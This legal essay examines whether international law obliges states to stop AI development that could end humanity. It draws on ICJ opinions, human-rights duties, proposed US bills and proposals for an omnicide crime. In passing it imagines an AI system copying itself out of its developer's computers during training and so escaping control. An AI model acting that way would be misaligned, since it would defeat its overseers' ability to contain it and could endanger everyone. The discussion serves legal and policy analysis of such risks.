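The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty under its own treaty. In May 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum. Nobody installed a ventilation system, and in April 1993 the methane exploded. The landslide that followed killed 39 people. In 2004 the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and said that states must regulate dangerous industrial activities through licensing, safety rules and supervision. The court said this duty applies to "any activity, whether public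 or not", so it would also cover a private AI laboratory.

The tip was an easier case than an AI system would be, because everyone agreed that methane explodes and experts had identified the dangerous site. Complaints made before any harm occurs have tended to fail when scientists disagree about the danger. In 1995 residents of French Polynesia complained to the Human Rights Committee that French nuclear tests beneath two atolls threatened their lives. The Committee rejected the complaint the following year. It said the residents had not shown that they qualified as victims, because the risk was highly controversial among scientists and the Committee could not determine who was right. General Comment 36 is more protective against future threats, but the Committee has not applied it to anything like extinction from AI.

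A government that had itself warned of the threat would find it hard to call it unforeseeable. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. A claimant could quote this to weaken any defence that Britain failed to check an AI system because it didn't know of the risk, though the quote would not prove that any particular system was dangerous.

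General Comment 36 also says that states must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad when the impact on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The United States, which joined the Covenant in 1992, rejects this reading and says that its obligations extend only to people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. That limit matters less in a case about extinction, because a system that threatened everyone would also threaten the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

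Enforcement is a greater weakness. General comments are not binding, although courts often give them considerable weight. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Americans cannot bring individual complaints to the Committee because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows them.

### Harm across borders

The other main duty requires each state to protect other states from harm that originates on its territory. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. From the 1920s its sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada did not own the smelter but had the power to control it, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. The tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and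 it imposed a system of instruments and emission limits on the smelter.

After mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, the ICJ held more broadly in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Later cases developed this into a duty of due diligence to prevent significant cross-border harm.

In 2001 the International Law Commission set out rules for preventing harm from hazardous activities that are otherwise lawful. The risks covered include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which roughly matches how the more optimistic experts see the risk from AI. Under these rules, a state must require prior authorization for such an activity, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, and notify the states likely to be affected, which means every state if the risk is extinction.

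Applying the 2001 rules to AI raises two doubts. First, the rules cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", and a developer could argue that software crossing a border is not a physical consequence in the way that smoke is. That argument is weak if the software causes a chemical plant to release poison gas, but stronger if people die because an AI-run banking system has collapsed. Second, states have never turned the rules into a treaty, although courts treat some of them as reflecting customary international law.

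A state can breach the procedural parts of this duty before any harm occurs. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By analogy, a government that allowed a dangerous training run without any assessment could already be in breach, even if the resulting system caused no harm.

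### The 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change is the most recent major statement of these duties. The General Assembly requested it on Vanuatu's initiative. The judges held unanimously that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate system. That duty binds even states that have left the climate treaties, and each state owes it to all the others.

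Private companies cause much of the harm, and some governments had argued that they were not responsible for what companies emit. The judges replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the companies' conduct does not count as the state's. A state may breach its duty if it does not adopt the laws needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction.

This reasoning would apply easily to a government that leaves an AI developer unregulated. The court's approach to risk, which considers the probability of harm together with its severity, would too. Under that approach, a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people would call for more care than a 50 per cent chance of polluting a lake.

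The opinion's factual basis is harder to apply to AI. The judges could rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main findings the governments before the court accepted. No body with similar authority has established how likely AI is to end humanity. The opinion also concerns harm to the environment, whereas an AI system might kill people without damaging the environment. A lawyer would have to use the older cases, in which the victims included farmers and sailors, to show that the underlying duty covers more than environmental harm. Advisory opinions are also not binding, and neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so other states could not sue them there over a breach of customary law without their consent.

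### The argument of "Confronting Catastrophic Risk"

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction, but it is not zero, and the harm would be irreversible.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.
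3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies beyond the environmental field in which it developed.
4. The right to life requires states to act against threats to life, and precaution extends this duty to threats that are still uncertain.

The first step is sound, although Druzin and colleagues overstate the evidence for it. They report that over a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or higher. This claim combines two surveys. In the first, researchers judged only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. In the second, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent, which would still be more than enough for the argument.

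The third step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues need precaution to be a general principle because no treaty applies it to AI, and they acknowledge that its exact legal content is still debated. The ICJ has never declared it a free-standing rule that binds all states. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the court said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting their treaty. In the climate opinion it treated precaution as part of due diligence, which helps their argument, but that opinion concerned a danger whose existence was not in serious dispute. Druzin and colleagues put AI in a different category, in which scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all. The Human Rights Committee's decision on the French tests shows how a complaint about that kind of threat can fail.

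The precautionary principle also leaves open how much a government must do. Critics quoted in the article say the principle is paralysing because regulation has risks too. If AI helps to develop a cancer treatment, a five-year delay will lead to the deaths of patients who also have a right to life. Under the principle, a government cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it could meet its obligation with an inspection regime, a temporary pause or a complete ban.

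But a more modest version of the argument doesn't need the third step. The 2001 rules already cover a low probability of disastrous harm, and the right to life covers foreseeable threats from companies. Together they support a duty to investigate credible warnings, assess the most capable systems before they can do harm, and keep the legal and practical power to stop them. They don't establish a duty to ban such systems, at least while informed governments can reasonably disagree about the danger.

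### What diligence might look like in American law

Some of these elements appear in bills before the United States Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals on the most advanced AI systems, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, possibly including California's. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model.

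The proposals differ in how early the government could intervene. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This resembles the prior authorization in the 2001 rules, but approval would come too late if a system copied itself out of the company's computers during training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might notice the danger sooner, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so how well it served as diligence would depend heavily on how the regulator used its power to block models.

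The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability may encourage developers to guard against accidents that their company would survive, but it adds little deterrence against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is an ordinary period for setting up a regulator, but a state would struggle to defend it as diligent if its officials believed that a dangerous system was a year away.

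A bill that Congress has not passed does not count as a measure taken by the United States. It could count against the government, because it is evidence that legislators knew of the risk and had identified ways to reduce it. Deadlock in Congress would not excuse a breach, since the legislature is part of the state and a state cannot rely on its internal law to justify breaking an international obligation. But failure to pass any of the three bills would not prove a breach. The United States could still have met its duty if existing powers let officials inspect a system and stop it in time, and they used those powers.

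### State duties and the four projects

A state that discovers Project A must use its police to stop it, because the threat to life is foreseeable and stopping the project would not be a disproportionate burden. The duties to regulate matter most for Project B, because criminal charges against its leaders may fail for lack of intent, but a government can violate the right to life through carelessness. Once officials have seen the company's forecasts, they would need a very good reason not to suspend the project while they check those forecasts.

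The state would have much less to prevent in Project C, because freely choosing not to have children does not deprive anyone of life. It would still have to make sure that nobody forces or deceives people into sterilization, and that the AI systems running hospitals and food supplies do not endanger the people who depend on them.

In Project D the company acts on the government's instructions, so its conduct counts as the state's own. Bosnia could not prove such a link in its case against Serbia. The state would be responsible for the killing as well as for failing to prevent it. If the project amounted to a crime against humanity, other governments would have to cooperate by lawful means to end it. They would also have to refuse to assist it, so a country supplying the chips would have to stop.

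## The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion and the legality of being able to end the species

International law has no general rule against possessing a nuclear arsenal, even one that could end the human species. Using an arsenal on that scale would almost certainly be unlawful. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, in which the judges wrote that these weapons could "destroy all civilization". The judges could not decide whether a state facing its own destruction may use them.

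### How the question reached the court

The request grew out of the World Court Project, a campaign by lawyers, doctors and peace groups, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). The World Health Organization asked for an opinion first, in 1993, but the judges held that they lacked jurisdiction to give one. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked more broadly whether using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law".

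The United States objected that the question was "vague and abstract", and Britain and France also opposed answering it. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer. They thought they could state the law without studying particular weapons or writing "scenarios".

### The reasoning step by step

The judges first considered which law applied. The right to life still applies in wartime, but whether a killing in war is "arbitrary" depends on the law of armed conflict. Environmental treaties do not remove the right to self-defense, though a state must consider environmental damage when deciding what force is proportionate. The legality of threatening or using nuclear weapons therefore depended mainly on the United Nations Charter, which governs when states may use force, and on humanitarian law, which governs how they fight.

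The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack with force that is necessary and proportionate. The judges did not think these limits ruled out nuclear weapons in every case, but said that states must take account of the weapons' profound risks.

The judges then looked for a specific ban on nuclear weapons and found none. Some states argued that treaties against poisoned weapons and poison gas already covered them, because radiation poisons people. The judges replied that states had understood those treaties to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. They did not find a ban in customary law either. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but the nuclear powers said this was only because the need had not arisen.

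Humanitarian law was a greater obstacle to the nuclear powers. It forbids states to attack civilians, use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, or cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The judges noted that no state had specified when such limited use would be justified or shown that it would not escalate. They found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but were not certain that every use would violate it.

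In its main conclusion, paragraph 105(2)E, the court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether their threat or use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The judges also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

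Paragraph 105(2)E passed by seven votes to seven, with the casting vote of the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria. The court was less evenly divided than the tie suggests. Three judges voted no because they wanted a stronger ruling against nuclear weapons. Including the seven who voted yes, ten of the fourteen judges considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful.

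### Genocide by nuclear weapon

Some states argued that using nuclear weapons could be genocide. They said judges could infer the intent to destroy a group from the attacker's disregard for the weapons' well-known effects. This argument is close to the knowledge-based reading of genocidal intent.

The judges replied in paragraph 26 that the prohibition of genocide would apply only if the attacker had the required intent "towards a group as such", and that this depended on the circumstances of each case. Disregard for the likely deaths was therefore not enough by itself to make an attack genocide.

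Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, disagreed with this treatment of intent. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996), he argued in another context that the effects of radiation "cannot in law be taken to be unintended", because everyone knows about them. On genocide, he thought that a weapon able to wipe out whole populations necessarily targets the nation it is fired at. Even his argument would not easily cover Project B, because the company does not direct its system at any nation.

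### Possessing, threatening and using

Suppose a state keeps a hundred nuclear missiles in silos. Its president announces that she will launch them if a neighbour invades, and when the neighbour invades, she launches them. The state has possessed the missiles, threatened to use them and used them.

The judges held that if using force would be unlawful in a given case, threatening it is unlawful too, so a state may not threaten a nuclear strike to seize territory. They did not accept that possessing nuclear weapons is always an unlawful threat. Possession may suggest that a state is prepared to use its weapons, but whether this counts as an unlawful threat depends on the use it has in mind. The judges declined to rule on deterrence, the policy of discouraging an attack by being visibly ready to retaliate.

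Stephen Schwebel, the court's American vice-president, thought the practice of deterrence was important evidence of what states accept. He pointed out in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* that without some threat of use, "deterrence would not deter". The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that five states have nuclear weapons, at least until disarmament, and he inferred that the law does not forbid every threat to use them.

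The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans development and possession, so a member state breaks the law by keeping a stock of weaponized anthrax even if it never intends to release it. A state's ability to kill on a vast scale is therefore unlawful only where a particular rule prohibits it, and no treaty contains such a rule for AI.

### Two dissents and a declaration

Weeramantry wanted the court to say that nuclear weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. He objected to the word "generally" because it left room for exceptions, and thought the uncertainty about self-defence was a mistake. A state under attack may fight back, but that does not settle which weapons it may use. He observed that nobody claims a state attacked with chemical weapons may reply with chemical weapons. He also thought a limited nuclear war was unlikely to stay limited, and cited Robert McNamara, a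 former American defence secretary, who had said the same.

Schwebel called the conclusion about state survival "astounding" because it meant the court had no opinion on the most important question about the use of force. He cited Hersch Lauterpacht, who had argued in 1933 that judges can assess a claim of self-defence like any other legal claim. Schwebel would have judged each use on its facts. He thought a nuclear depth charge that destroyed a submarine about to fire its own nuclear missiles might well be lawful, while a nuclear attack on an army in a desert could be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others.

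His main example of a lawful threat came from the 1991 Gulf War. Before the fighting began, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq not to use chemical or biological weapons and deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq did not use them. Its deputy prime minister later told Rolf Ekeus, a United Nations investigator, that the threat had been decisive, though Ekeus advised caution about that account.

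Weeramantry and Schwebel reached opposite conclusions but agreed about extinction. Schwebel wrote that nuclear war on a scale that could make much or all of the earth uninhabitable could not be lawful. Bedjaoui, whose position lay between theirs, reached a similar view. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) called nuclear weapons "the ultimate evil" and denied that the court was leaving open the possibility that they were lawful. A state that used them to save itself could endanger everyone, and he thought it "quite foolhardy" to put a state's survival above mankind's without hesitation.

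Paragraph 105(2)E has no exception for extinction, so read literally, it leaves open whether even a nuclear war that would kill everyone could be lawful, if the state that started it was fighting for its survival. That reading is hard to defend, because judges on opposite sides of the main dispute rejected it. Self-defence must also be proportionate, and killing eight billion people to save a country of fifty million is not proportionate in any ordinary sense.

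### Whether everything not forbidden is allowed

Some governments argued that the General Assembly had asked the wrong question. They said they did not need permission to use nuclear weapons, because states may do whatever international law does not forbid. This is the Lotus principle, named after a French steamship that collided with a Turkish one on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected that international law gave Turkey no power to do so. In 1927 the ICJ's predecessor ruled for Turkey because it found no rule against the prosecution. It held that judges may not presume "restrictions upon the independence of States".

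In 1996 the judges avoided deciding how broadly the Lotus principle applies. They noted that the nuclear powers either accepted or did not dispute that humanitarian law limited them, so it made no practical difference whether the question said "permitted" or "prohibited". They then found no specific authorization of nuclear weapons and no comprehensive ban. Under a strict version of the Lotus principle, the lack of a ban would have favoured the nuclear powers, unless a more general rule prohibited the weapons.

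Bedjaoui rejected the inference that the weapons were therefore lawful. He thought the 1927 ruling belonged to a time when international law did little more than keep independent states from interfering with one another, and when technology could not yet eradicate the human race. In his view, the earlier court had given permission because it found no reason for a prohibition, while the 1996 court did not decide either way. However, the judges also wrote that weapons are illegal because a rule prohibits them, not because no rule authorizes them, and supporters of the Lotus principle can still quote that statement.

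The duties to protect life and to prevent serious harm across borders already restrict what a state may allow, even though they do not mention AI. A government that hosts an AI developer would overlook these duties if it used the principle to argue that it may allow whatever no AI treaty forbids. The 1996 judges likewise applied humanitarian law to nuclear weapons, which were invented after most of its rules were written, and said that it also covers weapons "of the future".

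### Statements that went further

In resolution 1653 of 1961, the General Assembly declared that any state using nuclear weapons commits "a crime against mankind and civilization". Philosophers who protested against nuclear war later used the word omnicide for much the same idea. The Assembly's declaration has little legal force, although its wording seems to describe a crime of destroying humanity. The resolution passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and Schwebel noted that four of the five nuclear powers had voted against it. It also asked for consultations about a treaty to ban the weapons, which would have been less necessary if they were already clearly illegal.

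The 1996 judges accepted that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of customary law, but found that this resolution and its successors fell short because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Schwebel thought that repeating a resolution over strong opposition was a sign that it had failed to make law.

In a 1984 general comment, the Human Rights Committee said that states should prohibit the production, testing, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons, as well as their use, and recognize all of these as crimes against humanity. The word "should" suggests that the Committee was proposing a crime rather than describing an existing one. In General Comment 36 of 2018, it said that threatening or using weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life and "may amount to a crime under international law". It added that states must not develop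 or acquire such weapons and must keep them away from private groups, but tied these duties to states' existing international obligations.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds only the states that join it. It bans developing, possessing, threatening to use and using nuclear weapons under any circumstances, so it has no exception for a state's survival. Governments adopted it in July 2017 with 122 votes in favour, and it took effect in January 2021. The disarmament campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, counted 75 parties and 25 further signatories in September 2026, together just over half of the world's states.

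None of the nuclear powers has joined the treaty. At its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but postponed creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty gives its parties the ban that the judges could not find in 1996, but it is far from the "universal" prohibition they were looking for.

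### Why the Marshall Islands cases failed

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament. In April 2014 it filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and the other six did not agree to be sued.

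The judges dismissed the remaining three cases on 5 October 2016 without considering whether any of the governments had broken the duty. They held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. A dispute existed only if the government being sued knew, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its position. At a conference in Mexico two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had accused nuclear-armed states in general of failing in their duties, but had not specified what any one of them had done wrong. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case, the president's casting vote broke an eight-to-eight tie.

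The requirement seems too formal, since the three governments plainly knew of the disagreement once the proceedings had begun. A long dissent published with the Indian judgment (International Court of Justice, 2016) reviewed decades of United Nations resolutions as evidence that states regard nuclear weapons as unlawful, but the majority did not rule on that question.

A government that wants to sue over an AI developer can avoid the same result by writing to the developer's government before filing, naming the company and the system, and stating which obligation it believes that government is breaking.

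### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The judges were most troubled that the effects of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time". An AI system that could kill everyone shares this feature, but the judges' legal reasoning applies to it only in part.

The court was uncertain about the case of a state fighting for its survival, and no state needs AI succession to survive. A government that replaces its population with AI has not saved the country in any sense the judges meant. A state may need powerful AI to resist a rival's, but this gives it a reason to build AI it can control.

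A harder case is a government that accepts a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone because it expects a rival to conquer it otherwise. Its lawyers could cite paragraph 105(2)E, but self-defence requires an armed attack, and falling behind in a technological race is not an armed attack. Bedjaoui's objection also applies, because the government would be risking everyone's survival to protect its own.

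AI developers may also be private companies operating in peacetime. The Charter's rules on force bind states, and humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so neither directly governs a company that releases a product. In wartime, humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary, and it permits some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. The law is stricter in peacetime in this respect, because a government that lets a company endanger its population cannot rely on that permission.

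The biggest difference between a nuclear weapon and a running AI system is that a state can hold the weapon in reserve. The missile stays in its silo until somebody orders a launch, so the law can treat possession and use differently. An AI model stored on a disconnected drive can also be held in reserve. Once the system is running and can copy itself elsewhere, however, there may be no later order to forbid. If it escaped during training, its builders would have gone straight from developing it to something like using it. The ban on biological weapons is therefore a better model for such systems than the 1996 opinion, because it applies from development onwards.

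The opinion may be more useful as a precedent for asking the court about AI. The General Assembly could request an opinion on whether states may allow the development of systems expected to end humanity. The United States and China could not veto the request, and the court would not need their consent to answer it. In 1994 a simple majority was enough to make the request, and the judges answered about nineteen months later. But they could not reach a firm conclusion about nuclear weapons even with the evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the court would have much less agreed evidence about AI.

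The ministers in Project D could not use the 1996 opinion as a defence, because they are not responding to an attack and expect their own country to die. The judges did not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons within its own borders, but the ministers could not rely on that omission either, because the right to life also protects a government's own citizens. The opinion does not directly apply to the private groups behind Projects A and B, and it is irrelevant to Project C, which involves neither weapons nor force.

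## Omnicide and the proposals for a new crime

No treaty contains a crime of omnicide, but two philosophers have proposed something close to it. Émile Torres wants a convention against the intentional destruction of humanity. Catriona McKinnon wants an offence that also covers people who recklessly endanger humanity. The crime Torres proposes would fit Project A well. Only a crime like the one McKinnon proposes would cover all of Project B's leaders, but defining it and getting governments to accept it would be much harder.

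### Why Somerville rejected the word "war"

The American philosopher John Somerville usually gets the credit for coining the word "omnicide". He wanted a term that went further than "suicide" or "genocide", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Octogenarian Coined ‘Omnicide’ During Lifelong Push for Peace* (1986). The word is easy to form from Latin, so somebody may have used it before him.

In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn wrote that he could design a "doomsday machine", a device that would kill everyone on earth. His former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recounts, in a book excerpt that WTTW published, that Kahn thought it would take at most ten years to build and cost relatively little. Kahn considered the machine undesirable because it would be hard to control and a failure would kill "too many people".

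Somerville objected to the phrase "nuclear war" because people assume that a war can be won and may be just. Most of humanity had survived every earlier war, so one side could win, and he thought the resistance to Hitler had been just. If everyone died, no side would win and no just cause would remain. He thought that officials who spoke of "winnable" or "limited" nuclear war were using a familiar word to make killing everyone sound like a policy option. He also doubted that either superpower could limit such a war, because the other would have to cooperate.

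American philosophers also formed a group in 1981, called PANDORA ("Philosophers Against Nuclear Destruction of Rational Animals"). Members soon dropped the name because they found the acronym sexist, according to Concerned Philosophers for Peace's *Publications*. In 1983 about forty philosophers from ten countries met at a congress in Montreal, with speaking time divided equally between Marxists and non-Marxists. Participants in an open meeting there founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide and made Somerville president of its first conference, according to *Announcements/Chronique*, a notice in the journal *Dialogue*.

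Somerville's main demand was political. In 1984 he led a petition asking President Reagan to promise that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. Eighteen members of Congress signed it, but Reagan refused. Somerville was still making this argument in *War, omnicide and sanity* (1989), an essay on the lesson of the Cuban missile crisis.

His argument depends on nuclear war killing everyone. He told the Los Angeles Times that the superpowers' 50,000 large weapons could kill every person a dozen times over, but this only compares explosive power with the number of people and doesn't show that a war would kill them all.

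The journalist Jonathan Schell made a better case in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He drew on a 1975 report in which the National Academy of Sciences said that a large nuclear war might destroy up to 70 per cent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. With that much ozone gone, people would get incapacitating sunburn within about ten minutes, so survivors could not go out to grow food. Insects and animals might go blind, and the marine food chain might lose its base. Schell concluded that a full-scale war could end the human species, but acknowledged that he was relying as much on what scientists did not know as on what they knew.

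The physicist Brian Martin argued at the time that the likely toll from a nuclear war was several hundred million deaths, mostly in the north. Later research on smoke and crop failure points to far more deaths. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, which would still leave billions alive. The term "omnicide" therefore fits the worst case, but probably not every nuclear war.

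People have since stretched the word "omnicide" further. *Genocide scholars call climate disruption what it really is* reports a statement urging the field to stop being "bystanders in the face of what amounts to omnicide". The term may work as a moral appeal, but few people who burn fuel want anyone to die. A criminal court would need a definition that specified whose conduct counted and what they had to know.

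### What extinction adds to the deaths

The crime of extermination has no upper limit on the number of victims, so the law may need no new crime if killing everyone is only a very large massacre. The case for a separate crime is stronger if extinction also destroys something that a massacre leaves intact.

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders wrote in *Reflections on the H Bomb*, an essay for Dissent, that creation out of nothing had once been the mark of God's omnipotence, and that people now had the opposite power, to reduce everything to nothing. Individuals had always been mortal, but he argued in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) that mankind as a whole had become "killable". He included past generations in this, because if present-day mankind dies, "that which has been, dies with it".

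This is hard to take literally, since nothing can now prevent Mozart from having lived. But the dead depend on the living to remember them and to finish what they started. In a story by Anders, Noah puts on mourning clothes before the flood and grieves for people who are still alive, because nobody will be left to mourn them afterwards.

Schell was more concerned with the future. He distinguished the deaths of everyone now alive from what he called the second death, the loss of all the generations who would have followed. According to *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983), he considered extinction immeasurably more significant than the largest massacre short of it. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit similarly held that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Today,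 the surviving 1 per cent would be about 80 million people, who could have descendants for a very long time.

Schell also thought that we have no right to gamble with the whole future and should treat a chance of extinction as if it were a certainty, though he accepted that the two differ mathematically. This is close to a moral argument for punishing recklessness as severely as intention. Taken literally, his view goes too far, because nearly any powerful technology carries some conceivable chance of extinction.

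Supporters of AI succession could accept much of what Anders and Schell say about loss and still disagree with them about human extinction. An AI civilization might preserve Mozart's music and continue indefinitely, and Shiller thinks its members could have better lives than ours. A law intended to prohibit Project A should therefore specifically protect human beings, because a crime of ending "civilization" or "intelligent life" would give the project's members a defence.

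The German literary scholar Ulrich Horstmann is one of the few writers to have openly recommended annihilating humanity. In *Das Untier* ("The Beast", 1983), he argued that humanity should end itself through deliberate nuclear war and leave the earth as lifeless as the moon. Unlike Shiller, he accepted killing as the method. He called his thinking "anthropofugal", or fleeing from the human. Some readers take the book as satire. Horstmann received the Kleist Prize, a major German literary award, in 1988. Under a broad offence of advocating omnicide, a court could have to decide whether such a book is criminal.

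### Torres's convention and McKinnon's postericide

In a 2021 paper, Torres proposed a specialized convention on omnicide, defined as the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres argued that omnicide differs in important ways from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses may soon let many governments and private actors end humanity while acting alone. Torres offered the paper as a foundation for later work rather than a complete theory of the crime.

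The claim about genocide is persuasive, because someone who wants everybody dead has not singled out a protected group. The claim about crimes against humanity is only partly right as a description of current law. If Project A's group counts as an organization, a mass release of its virus would already be extermination under Article 7 of the Rome Statute. But a lone biologist falls outside Article 7 no matter how many people die, and Torres expects technology to empower this kind of actor.

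The argument from urgency is harder to reconcile with the proposed remedy, a new convention. Work on a convention on crimes against humanity began in 2008, and Human Rights Watch (2025) expects states to adopt it in 2029 at the earliest. At the same pace, a convention on omnicide proposed in 2021 would be ready in 2042. States moved faster on the Genocide Convention, but that was in the aftermath of the Holocaust.

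McKinnon proposes a broader crime, "postericide", which *Endangering Humanity* (2017) defines as intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is "fit to bring about near human extinction". It differs from the crime Torres proposes in three ways that affect the projects.

The first is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A company leader who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and launches anyway is plausibly reckless, but does not intend anyone's death under the ICC's rules.

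A person could be guilty of postericide for exposing humanity to a serious danger of extinction even if everybody survives, just as drunk driving is an offence even if the driver hits no one. This means the crime could be tried in court, which would be impossible after a completed extinction.

Finally, the words "near human extinction" cover a perpetrator who expects some people to survive, in a bunker or on a remote island, for example. This wording also makes it unnecessary to argue over whether a plan would have reached even the most remote villages in the Amazon.

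McKinnon's definition requires the conduct to be systematic. This preserves some of the collective character of existing international crimes, but it is also a weakness, because a biologist who acts alone and releases one virus may not meet the requirement. Torres's emphasis on lone actors lends support to dropping it.

McKinnon's proposal could also cover much more than AI or engineered viruses. In 2019 she suggested in the *UNESCO Courier* that investigators might start with the organizations behind climate denial and the fossil fuel companies that had funded them. Before convicting anyone, judges would have to decide whether climate change could bring humanity near extinction, which is disputed.

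### Ecocide as a model

The campaign against ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, is an example of an attempt to add a crime to the Rome Statute. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation published a definition. Philippe Sands, who has written about the history of Lemkin and Lauterpacht, was one of the panel's chairs. The definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term.

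In *200 Words to Save the Planet*, Mackintosh (2021) argues that severe environmental damage deserves an international crime because actions in one country can affect people across the globe. That reasoning applies even more clearly to human extinction.

Ecocide would not itself be a good charge against someone who ended humanity. The definition in the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide* protects the earth, including its biosphere, and outer space. A prosecutor could argue that people are part of the biosphere, but a virus that killed only humans might leave forests and fish stocks healthier.

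The definition is more useful as a guide to drafting. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, explains that "wanton" is close to recklessness. An act is wanton if the expected damage would clearly be excessive relative to the expected social and economic benefits. Killean finds this test too hard to meet and too permissive of profitable environmental destruction. Defenders of the test reply that without some weighing of damage against benefits, the crime would cover too much ordinary economic activity.

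The same test would work badly for extinction. Project B's company could ask judges to weigh new medicines and cheap energy against a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Killean suggests a tiered approach for ecocide, with an absolute ban on the worst harms and a balancing test for lesser ones. A drafter could adapt this by banning, whatever its benefits, any project whose leaders expect humanity to end, and balancing benefits against risk only where extinction is unlikely.

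In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute as its fifth crime. The proposal went to the working group that examines amendments but has not been adopted. Adoption would take a two-thirds majority, or 84 of the 125 member states. Under Article 121(5), the ICC could not try the new crime if it was committed by nationals of a member state that had not accepted the amendment, or on that state's territory. Some parliaments have already acted, including Belgium's, which put ecocide in a new penal code in 2024. An omnicide amendment would have to go through the same procedure, and no comparable campaign supports it.

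### How many routes to omnicide have a culprit

A new crime can help only where a person has done something that deserves punishment. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide all possible cases in which all or almost all humans are killed into five categories, according to who, if anyone, intends the killing. It may be unintentional, or intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. They illustrate each category with a story, and the table applies two legal questions to these stories.

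| Where the intent lies | Critch and Tsimerman's story | Does a human intend the death of nearly everyone? | Could a human have knowingly risked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
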